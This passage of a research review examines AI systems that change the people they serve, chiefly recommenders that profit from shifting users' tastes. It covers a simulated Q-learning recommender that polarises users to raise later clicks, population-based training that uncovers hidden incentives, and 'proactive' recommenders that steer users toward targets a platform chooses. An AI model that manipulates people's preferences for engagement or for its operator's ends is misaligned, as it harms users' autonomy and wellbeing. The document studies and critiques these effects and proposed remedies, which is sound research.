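Showing people what the robot is doing might make its guidance easier to reject. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) had 25 people use an arm that displayed or spoke its guess about their goal. With this feedback, the guess matched the user's goal more of the time and changed less often. Trust rose significantly in only one case, when a single box on a screen marked the guessed object in a cluttered sorting task (5.52 out of 7, against 4.56 without feedback). A similar screen could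 show which goal a robot prefers and why, but the study did not test that, since its robot had no preferred goal of its own.

Correct help can still make people feel less in control. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, blended people's commands with those of a robot that already knew the right object. As the robot's share rose, the arm took shorter paths, but the 24 participants felt less in control. Nikolaidis and colleagues asked about trust and collaboration but not about control, so their survey could have missed a similar effect.

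Collier and colleagues also let people set the robot's share of control with a dial. In 54% of 192 trials, the average setting stayed at or near the starting value of one half. People chose close to full autonomy in 20% of trials and fully manual control in 5%. The starting value may have influenced their choices. Participants came from the general population, and Collier and colleagues warn that people with disabilities may experience control differently.

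Some newer systems optimise for trust. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) built a car that estimates whether a driver sees it as assertive or defensive, and plans its moves so that the driver doesn't come to see it as easy to exploit. A single weight sets the balance between influence and trust. In repeated merges, the car performed about as well as cars that keep their influence by being unpredictable, and people trusted it significantly more. But the planner's trust term rewards predictable behaviour, and a car can be predictable while still pushing people around.

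Other recent work studies goals that change for reasons unrelated to the robot. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), an audio prompt told participants when to switch goals. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) consider a cook who abandons one recipe for another. They criticise methods that try to change people's goals for assuming that people are uncertain and open to influence. Their robot does not favour any recipe, but it still steers the cook by doing the steps that many recipes share, which leaves the cook with the steps that reveal the recipe. Javdani and colleagues' robot has no incentive to steer people into revealing their goals, because it plans as if it will learn the goal anyway.

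### Helping without a model of the goal

Instead of asking what the person wants, a robot can try to increase what they are able to do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, measure this by empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A; S_T \mid s)$$

$A$ is a sequence of the person's actions, $S_T$ is the situation $T$ steps later, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the actions reveal about that situation. If chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations the person can reach. Someone who can reach 8 places has 3 bits of empowerment, and opening a door to 8 more places raises it to 4 bits.

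Du and colleagues first tested this on a grid where an assistant could move four blocks that surrounded a simulated person. An assistant that inferred the person's goal from a list of two always succeeded when the list included the true goal, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the list left out the true goal, the assistant succeeded only 55% of the time. It sometimes put a block on the true goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence. The empowerment assistant, which didn't use a list of goals, always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average.

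Robots can also learn goals that designers did not list. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a study with 12 people, the robot began with no skills, and users had to steer it through the entire first task.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot that could not see the flags. The copilot earned reward for successful landings. Adding a small bonus for a rough measure of empowerment raised the landing rate from 17% to 33%, mainly because the copilot kept the craft slow and stable. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The player's goal is to land, but landing lowers empowerment because the craft can no longer go almost anywhere, as it can while hovering.

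The same problem arises whenever people want something that narrows their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. It also proves that, over long enough horizons, high empowerment guarantees people a certain level of reward. But the proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all situations. It covers only their average reward, so it guarantees nothing to someone with one narrow goal.

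That work made empowerment practical in larger settings. In one cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, its assistant scored 91 with simulated partners, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards and 69 for one that acted at random.

To make the calculation feasible, the method replaces what the person could do with what they actually do. This again gives the assistant a reason to influence them. Mutual information can't exceed the variety in a person's actions, so the assistant scores zero with someone who always heads straight for one goal, however much it helps. If it could make that person hesitate between goals, its score could rise. The formula allows this, but the experiments do not show it happening.

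Empowering one person can take power from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a bystander on the grid and compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. Depending on what the assistant could do, one that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, and one that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The gap was widest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, with 27% for the first and 96% for the second.

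Yang and colleagues suggest the difference comes from how the assistants model the bystander. The empowerment assistant assumes the bystander moves at random, and it already accounts for those movements. The other assistant treats the movements as noise that obscures the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes that noise.

They also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts where the original objective had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals.

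## Recommender systems that profit when users' tastes change

Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot arm could plan to change people's goals because its designers gave it an equation for how people adapt. A recommender system can learn to change people's tastes without one, if training rewards it for what users do later as well as for what they do next.

Many recommenders only predict the user's next response. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) describes social media platforms as choosing posts largely by the views, clicks and watch time they are likely to generate. A post may still change the user's taste, and later predictions will then reflect the new taste, but the system did not choose the post to cause that change.

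A recommender that uses reinforcement learning estimates something else. One standard method, Q-learning, stores a number $Q(s, a)$ for showing item $a$ in situation $s$. The number estimates the total reward from then on, provided that the recommender chooses as well as it can afterwards. After each recommendation, the method moves the number towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, such as 1 for a click, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ says how much future reward counts. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next click matters. With $\gamma$ close to 1, an item's number rises if users tend to click a lot in the situations that follow it. It rises in the same way whether the item revealed a taste the user already had or gave them a new one. The method never has to represent the difference.

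### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse this possibility with a causal influence diagram. They start with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice likes politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's taste, $\theta$, which affects what the recommender observes next. Since reading can change people's interests, it also needs an arrow from each recommendation to the user's later taste. The diagram then has the same path from recommendation through the user to the reward as Everitt and colleagues' recommender example, so the recommender has an instrumental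 control incentive on the user's taste.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can also raise its expected reward by changing a user's taste. They say the recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect taste. This comparison doesn't require defining what a home page would show if the recommender did nothing. However, nobody can train a recommender on real users whose tastes are guaranteed not to respond to recommendations.

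Remedies for a similar problem, reward tampering, mostly don't work for recommenders. In reward tampering, an AI interferes with the rule that scores it, for example by distorting its own estimate of what its designers intended. A recommender's scoring rule stays the same, with a click still worth one point, but the user, who is part of the environment, changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that three proposed remedies for reward tampering work only if the hidden variable doesn't affect what the AI observes next. A recommender can't meet this condition, because its hidden variable is the user's tastes, which it learns about from clicks.

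The remaining remedy, proposed by Everitt and colleagues, is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user's taste predicts. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that if a user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, a recommender relying on an outdated model will keep showing them little about it. Updating the model would require distinguishing such changes from those the recommender caused, and penalties on preference shifts have the same problem.

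### Thirty recommendations

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested in simulation whether Q-learning would exploit user tampering. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It received a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.999$. It could observe only how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked.

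There were five types of user. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from each of the other sources. Whenever the recommender showed left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposite side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles grew by a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. Centrist users did not react this way.

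The trained recommender treated left-wing users in three overlapping phases. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles to users who were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and mostly showed centrists what they already liked. The pattern held over 10,000 test sessions for each type of user. It also held when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender, and when they tested it on four types of user that had not appeared in training.

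A calculation with an assumed factor of 1.1 shows how this increases clicks. If the recommender shows a strong-left user 30 left-wing articles, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, it can expect only 0.7 clicks from them, but the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article rises to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then get an expected 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. A recommender that predicts only the next click would never start with the right-wing articles, because each is less likely to get a click than a left-wing one.

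Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simple baseline that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned a reward similar to the trained recommender's, and they conclude that training leads to tampering even when other policies do about as well. But the baseline also polarised users, though by accident, because its ten random picks included about three articles from the opposing side. Its reward therefore doesn't show how well a recommender could do without polarising anyone.

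The simulation is also very small, with three sources and a polarisation rule that its designers chose. They used a simple form of Q-learning because, unlike the neural-network versions that platforms would use, it is guaranteed to find the best policy. That guarantee requires the recommender to observe everything relevant, but here the users' tastes are hidden. The simulation shows that Q-learning can exploit changes in taste without modelling them, but not how often a commercial system would do so.

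Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models, and using reinforcement learning only for those that represent interests other than users' engagement, such as the interests of content creators or society at large. The engagement model would not look ahead. This may not remove the incentive entirely, since a model that maximises creators' long-run income could also gain by shifting users' tastes towards those creators' work. The proposal also requires the engagement model to remain myopic.

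### When a myopic learner stops being myopic

Myopia can fail even when designers set the horizon to a single step. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A news recommender could cause one by changing its users' interests or driving some users away, and either might make clicks easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues say an incentive is present if such a shift would improve performance, and hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited training. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

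They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward now but reduces the next step's reward by 1, so a learner that counts only the immediate reward should defect. Cooperating represents giving up reward now to cause a shift that brings more reward later, so a supposedly myopic learner that mostly cooperates fails the test. In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, and deliberately predicting one poorly made the other easier to predict on the next step.

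Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained to maximize only its immediate reward, but learners that had recently cooperated had an advantage when scores were compared, so their behavior could spread. Large populations often failed the tests, especially when copying was frequent.

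A longer horizon in the selection process explains only part of this, because some populations failed even when copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute these failures to a correlation between cooperation and good situations, which arises because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago.

To check this explanation, they ran Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ and no population. The learner took a random action 10% of the time and otherwise mostly repeated itself, so its record of each action came mainly from steps where it had just taken the same action. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, and longer runs did not correct the mistake. This happened only when the learner was given a particular starting memory and starting situation, and without them it always defected.

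The third experiment was a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a type of article raised the user's interest in it, and users came back more often when the top article interested them. The recommender, a small neural network, predicted which article the user would choose. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised its accuracy sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically narrowed to a single type after a few hundred steps. Users changed even without population-based training, because Krueger and colleagues built the environment that way. But among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts when accuracy was above 60% and smaller ones when it was below.

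Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner causes a shift, the next learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that caused it. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training, though small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. In the news recommender, it had no significant effect on how far or how fast users changed. The copies had already diverged, and what worked for one group of users could fail for another. Real groups of users also differ, so the remedy may not suit a real platform.

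Companies do something similar to population-based training when they run several versions of a recommender and keep the one with the most engagement after a month. Each version may be trained to predict only the next click, but the company's choice rewards effects that last a month. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case, but by their reasoning, it could reveal an incentive that nobody would find by inspecting any one version's training objective.

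### Whether engagement measures what people want

All of these systems count engagement as success. This measure also implies a model of people, in which they click on what they want and spend more time on what they value more, so a longer visit means a better recommendation.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) replaces this assumption with a model that builds on work by Kleinberg and colleagues. In the model, a considered process determines whether a user starts on an item, and an impulsive one determines how long they continue. In one example, someone at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Once the singer's songs start, this person listens for longer than they would to calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening time will therefore choose the singer, although calm music is worth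 more to the listener.

The listener can resist by refusing the singer's songs, but must refuse them often. Suppose people listen to the singer for 30 minutes on average and to calm music for 10. The algorithm gains by switching to calm music only if the listener refuses the singer's songs more than two-thirds of the time.

Refusing also has a cost, since the singer's songs are worth something. Let $r(a)$ be the value of the tempting item and $r(b)$ the value of the better one. When most other users like the tempting item, the algorithm offers it by default. A user who accepts it every time gets $r(a)$ at every step. A user who refuses it gets nothing now and $r(b)$ from the next step on, because the refusal shows what kind of user they are. Refusing is worthwhile only if the user looks far enough ahead:

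$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma_H} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

Here $\gamma_H$ is how much the user values the next step relative to the current one, and the left-hand side is the user's effective horizon. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the user needs a horizon of more than 5 steps; if the singer is worth 9, more than 10. A less patient user accepts the singer's songs every time, and the algorithm records that user as satisfied.

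Shirali finds that this burden shrinks if users can send a signal at a small loss to themselves. Suppose the listener can press a "not interested" button that lowers their payoff by 0.5. Pressing it identifies the listener's type to the algorithm, so they can sometimes play the singer's songs without being mistaken for another type. They must still refuse about two-thirds of the time, or the algorithm would profit from offering the singer. When the singer is worth 8, the necessary horizon falls from 5 steps to about 3.9.

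These results come from a model that assumes users know what each item is worth to them and the algorithm knows how users behave. The model also keeps users' interests fixed during a session, so the algorithm profits from an existing conflict without changing anyone's taste. Correcting for changes in taste would therefore not help this listener.

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who weigh goal-directed planning against habits that develop over time from past rewards. With a recommender that maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly came to choose short-term rewards over their long-term interest. Livella and colleagues then added a second module that earned reward when users avoided content and lost reward when they stayed for long sessions.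 This reduced the addictive pattern, but many users eventually left altogether. When each interaction updated both modules, more users settled into moderate use. The second module treats very long sessions as a bad sign, which may be a better assumption for some people than for others, since a long session could also be spent watching a film.

Some field data also suggest that engagement and satisfaction can diverge. Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Time spent on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media overall. A system scored on time spent would count the change on X as an improvement. But the survey results combine the three platforms, so they don't show that the people who spent more time on X enjoyed it less.

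### Whether ranking changes attitudes

A recommender has an incentive to change people's attitudes only if the change also increases engagement. Field experiments have mostly tested whether ranking changes attitudes, rather than whether those changes increase engagement.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. After a week of seeing far fewer of these posts, participants rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more of these posts rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder.

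Neither change significantly affected engagement. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A system that maximises clicks might therefore show more political posts, including more hostile ones, even if the hostility itself doesn't increase engagement.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people, five alternative rankings and six months of use around the same election. Overall, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. These effects are small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

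Two of the rankings had a significant effect individually, and one of those added news from ideologically diverse sources. This is some evidence against the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation that articles from the other side always polarise people. Their general concern doesn't depend on that rule, since reinforcement learning could exploit any other effect on taste that raised later clicks.

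Both experiments used rankings that researchers had designed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between parties.

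The accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. This could explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning the algorithm off. However, people had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have differed in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure.

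A system with a long horizon could exploit an effect that lasts after the recommendations stop. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), which is more relevant to incentives, reports a controlled experiment outside any real platform in which rewarding engagement and personalising rankings together increased polarisation. The experiment doesn't show whether the polarised users then engaged more because their views had changed, and neither do Gauthier and colleagues' data. Engagement rose when people switched to X's algorithm, but the posts it showed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so people may just have found them more interesting.

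## Predicting and penalising the changes a recommender causes

Field experiments show what a ranking does to people only after they have used it for weeks. To compare rankings in advance, a platform would have to predict how each would change users. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rules of such change by hand, but *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains that they can instead be learned from data. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) did this, then used the predictions to penalise a recommender for changing its users. A better model of how people change is supposed to protect them here, whereas Sagheb's car used one to hold drivers back for longer.

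### Learning how preferences move

A platform's logs record what it showed each user and what the user picked, but not what the user preferred. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as a list $x$, so that the item is worth $x \cdot u_t$ to the user. To connect preferences to choices, they assume a version of the Boltzmann rule:

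$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto s_t(x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u_t}$$

where $s_t(x)$ is the share of the feed that consists of items like $x$.

A neural network takes a user's history of feeds and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their preferences at the next step. The choice rule turns that distribution into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices in the log. The designers don't specify how preferences change, so to predict well, the network has to capture how earlier feeds altered them.

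The network can then simulate a user's responses to a policy that has never run. The network predicts the user's preferences, the new policy builds a feed, and the program draws a choice at random from the predicted probabilities. The program adds the feed and the choice to the history, then repeats the cycle. Averaging many runs gives a forecast for the whole user base.

The penalty is harder to compute because it requires an estimate of what a user would prefer now if another policy had served them from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues train two more networks to produce this estimate. The first estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The second starts from those preferences and predicts how they would have developed under the other policy. Since no log contains the same person's history under two policies, the second network is trained to reconstruct each user's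 actual history from the estimated starting point.

### A penalty for leaving the trusted region

Carroll and colleagues name a few ways preferences could develop that they are willing to trust, called safe shifts, and treat departures from these as suspect, rather than trying to define harmful change. The first candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences, which they consider very crude because people change anyway. The second is "natural" change. Ideally, this is how preferences would develop if the user could see and weigh everything on offer. No such data exist, so they substitute the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed.

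They measure the departure of a policy $\pi$ from a safe shift by

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $x_t$ is what the user picks under $\pi$. If someone picks a video worth 0.9 by their present preferences and 0.2 by the safe ones, that step adds 0.7. The measure does not compare the two sets of preferences directly. A user whose tastes have changed a great deal adds nothing as long as they pick things that would have been worth just as much to them without the change.

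Training subtracts this distance from engagement, once for each baseline, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Collecting the terms gives

$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,R_{\text{now}} + \nu_1 R_{\text{initial}} + \nu_2 R_{\text{random}}$$

Each $R$ is the total value of the user's choices, judged by their current preferences, their initial preferences, or the preferences they would have had after a random feed. The three terms have equal weight in the experiments, so $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are both one third.

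Carroll and colleagues call the safe shifts a trust region, but in this form the region has no strict boundary, because enough extra engagement can outweigh the penalty for leaving it, however far the shift goes. The distance can also be negative. This happens when the user's picks suit their baseline preferences better than their present ones, and the recommender then receives a bonus. Sun and colleagues' courteous car could not receive such a bonus.

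### Results with the true simulator

Carroll and colleagues also simulated the users, to check the method against preferences they could see. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. Users start at around 130° and tend to move towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. How consistently they choose, $\beta$, also depends on their preference. It has peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°, so a recommender can get the most engagement from users near 270°.

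With a random feed, users drifted towards 80°. A recommender with a long horizon pushed them the other way and concentrated them in one region. The scores below can be negative because an item that is perfect for a user at 270° scores −0.77 for a user still at 130°. Each score is the total for a session, averaged over 1,000 sessions.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
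|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system did best of all when judged by the preferences it had produced, but its recommendations were worth about nothing when judged by the preferences users arrived with. The penalised system scored 5.28 and 6.21 on the same two measures. It also had the highest sum of the two scores, which is unsurprising because it was trained to maximise that sum. The more useful result is that engagement fell by 2.21 points, or about 30%, compared with the unpenalised system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

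Without a penalty, the myopic recommender moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far. The penalty helped the myopic recommender less than the long-horizon one, because the myopic recommender couldn't plan around the slow effects of its feeds.

### Results with the learned model

A real platform would not know the true rules by which its users change, and could not safely train an untested policy on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon training with the learned model simulating the users. They scored the resulting policies twice, once with the true simulator and once with the learned model's estimates.

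| Measure | No penalty: true | No penalty: estimated | Penalty: true | Penalty: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| By initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| By random-feed preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on the learned model lowered the penalised policy's true sum only slightly, from 16.05 to 15.52. But the learned model was far less accurate about the unpenalised policy, estimating its sum at more than twice the true value. Measured against the random-feed baseline, that estimate even had the wrong sign. The errors were largest for the policy that influenced users most, where a platform most needs a warning.

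Carroll and colleagues reply that the model still ranks the two policies correctly, scoring the penalised one well above the unpenalised one. That is enough for choosing between them, but not for a rule such as "launch nothing that scores below zero by the random-feed baseline", which the unpenalised policy would have passed. The estimates also misordered two policies that were close, putting the penalised policy trained on the learned model slightly ahead of the one trained on the true simulator when it was in fact slightly behind.

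The logs also favoured the method to a fair degree. In half of the 10,000 recorded sessions, the recommender showed the random feed 80% of the time, so the network's training data included plenty of behaviour close to its own baseline. In the other half, it showed feeds picked at random from a set of feeds, each concentrated on one kind of content. A commercial log would contain much less of either. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model's predictions can be wrong for a policy very unlike those in the data, and hope that platforms have logs from many different policies.

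The random-feed baseline only partly answers Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection that a penalty can't distinguish changes the recommender caused from changes it didn't. The baseline can include a change that most users would undergo anyway, such as becoming interested in an election, but it is less useful for changes specific to one person. The network predicts the baseline from the user's estimated starting preferences, so if someone later takes up running on a doctor's advice, their current preferences will reflect it but their baseline mostly won't. The recommender is then penalised for showing them running videos.

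The method also depends on the assumed choice rule, since a wrong $\beta$ distorts the inferred strength of a preference. The simulation avoids this problem by giving every preference the same strength. Carroll and colleagues argue that hidden preferences are too difficult to infer without assuming some choice rule, and that a wrong rule can usually be detected because it predicts users' picks less well. When they gave the network a moderately wrong $\beta$, its estimates stayed close to the best possible, but larger errors made them worse. However, comparing predictions with picks can't distinguish between two rules that predict the same picks. It also wouldn't identify the problem with Shirali's distracted listener, whose picks are perfectly predictable but aren't what the listener wants on reflection. Carroll and colleagues concede that their "preferences" explain behaviour in the moment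 but don't capture long-term preferences well.

### Which changes are acceptable

A random feed is not neutral. If nine-tenths of a site's videos are about football, it promotes football. Even in the simulation, where content was spread evenly around the circle, the random feed moved users from 130° towards 80°. That drift counts as natural under one baseline and as a departure under the other.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls the idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift promising but says "the execution is lacking". Some users welcome the way a recommender changes them. The paper argues that separating those changes from unwelcome ones requires learning people's meta-preferences, their preferences about which preferences to have. Someone who joins a music service to learn to like opera would get little help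 from a system that scores opera by their initial tastes.

Carroll and colleagues anticipate part of this. They accept that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so their method will penalise some harmless policies, and they say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. They hedge by adding several imperfect measures together. In defence of their approach, they argue that current systems in effect set the penalty for changing people at zero.

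It is also hard to decide when a person's preferences count as initial. When Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment on X, 76% of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed. A log that started that day would include any changes the algorithm had already made to their preferences in its record of their "initial" preferences. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on these participants' attitudes, so briefly using a different feed may not reveal what they would have thought if they had never used the algorithmic one. The network that works backwards to a user's initial preferences addresses this problem, but only as far back as the log goes.

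### The same predictor in other hands

A model that predicts how feeds change people is equally useful for changing them on purpose. If a platform replaced the user's initial preferences in the penalised objective with the preferences it wants the user to have, the same term would reward the recommender for steering the user towards those preferences.

Researchers on "proactive recommendation" already build systems with this aim. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance*, present it as a remedy for filter bubbles. They take an ordinary recommender model trained on logs and rank each item $i$ by

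$$\hat{p}_{i} \times \left(\hat{e}_j \cdot \hat{e}_u' - \hat{e}_j \cdot \hat{e}_u\right)$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the chance that the user accepts the item, and the bracket is the predicted rise in their interest in a target item $j$ if they do. The terms $\hat{e}_u$ and $\hat{e}_u'$ represent the user before and after accepting the item. Over 20 rounds with simulated users, interest in the target rose by 0.26 on a scale with a maximum of 1, while an ordinary recommender left it almost unchanged. The share of recommendations that users accepted fell from 56% to 40%.

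*ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) is more direct about whose interests the target serves. One of its examples is a streaming service that has just acquired an exclusive jazz catalogue and needs people to want it. The system uses reinforcement learning to plan a path of recommendations, such as one that leads a science-fiction fan through *WALL-E* and *Zootopia* to a comedy. A user simulator fitted to real logs supplies the reward, which rises with the user's predicted interest in the target and with the chance that they accept each step.

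That simulator may exaggerate the system's power to change people's tastes. It adds the planned films to the user's history as if the user had chosen them, and then predicts interest in the comedy. But people in the logs who chose *Zootopia* may already have liked comedies, so the predicted interest can rise without anyone's taste having changed. Carroll and colleagues' simulation is less prone to this mistake because it draws each choice from the predicted probabilities instead of fixing it in advance.

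### Letting users say what they want

Instead of inferring preferences from clicks and then correcting for influence, a recommender can ask. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type requests such as "I want content that helps me learn about other perspectives". The system adds a term for the request to the usual score:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i) + w\, v(u,i,r)$$

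The base score mostly predicts engagement, $v$ estimates how well item $i$ would satisfy user $u$ given request $r$, and $w$ sets the balance between the two. Asking a language model to judge every item for every request would be far too slow, so the designers collected 220,000 such judgements in advance and trained two smaller models to imitate them. One turns requests into lists of numbers, and the other does the same for items. Multiplying the two lists gives $v$, so a new request needs only one run of a language model.

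This is a different human model, in which people know something about what they want that their clicks don't show. A request can express a meta-preference, which neither baseline could. The request also stays the same when the user's taste changes, so changing the taste doesn't raise $v$. This protection lasts only until the user writes a new request, because a recommender with a long horizon could gain by leading people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. The base score still rewards engagement, and the platform would normally choose $w$.

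Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, looked for films for eight minutes using typed requests and filters for genre and decade, and for another eight minutes using only the filters. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, the ease of expressing preferences at 6.2 and 3.2, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9, all significant differences. With requests, 5% of the recommended films were ones they had already seen, compared with 15% without. They marked 16% of films as interesting with requests and 14% without. That difference was not significant, but a study this small could miss a moderate one. Letterboxd users are also unusually keen on films and probably better than most people at describing what they like. The sessions were too short to show whether requests keep people's preferences from drifting.

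Nobody appears to have tried the preference-shift penalty on a real platform, but Meta has tested a system based on stated preferences. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi et al., 2026) describes a language model that keeps a written profile of what each user says they like and dislike, removes posts that conflict with it, and blends its own scores with predicted engagement. Over several months of live traffic in the US and Canada, users dismissed 1.70% fewer posts and disliked 2.74% fewer than a control group. Offering the new feedback options without acting on them did not significantly reduce either. The test covered only one-tap options that the model wrote for each post, such as a topic or style to see less of, not free text.

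Meta's existing models are trained on behaviour to predict how likely a user is to press "show less" on a post. In an offline test, the 90th-percentile prediction was 0.199 for posts that conflicted with the user's stated wishes and 0.208 for posts that matched them, so the models failed to pick out the posts that people had said they didn't want.

Xu and colleagues reported a 0.16% rise in the consumption of new interests and counted it as a success, but they did not measure whether the system changed anyone's preferences. The same rise could count as a departure from users' initial preferences. The profile also adds interests that users did not name but that are related to ones they did.

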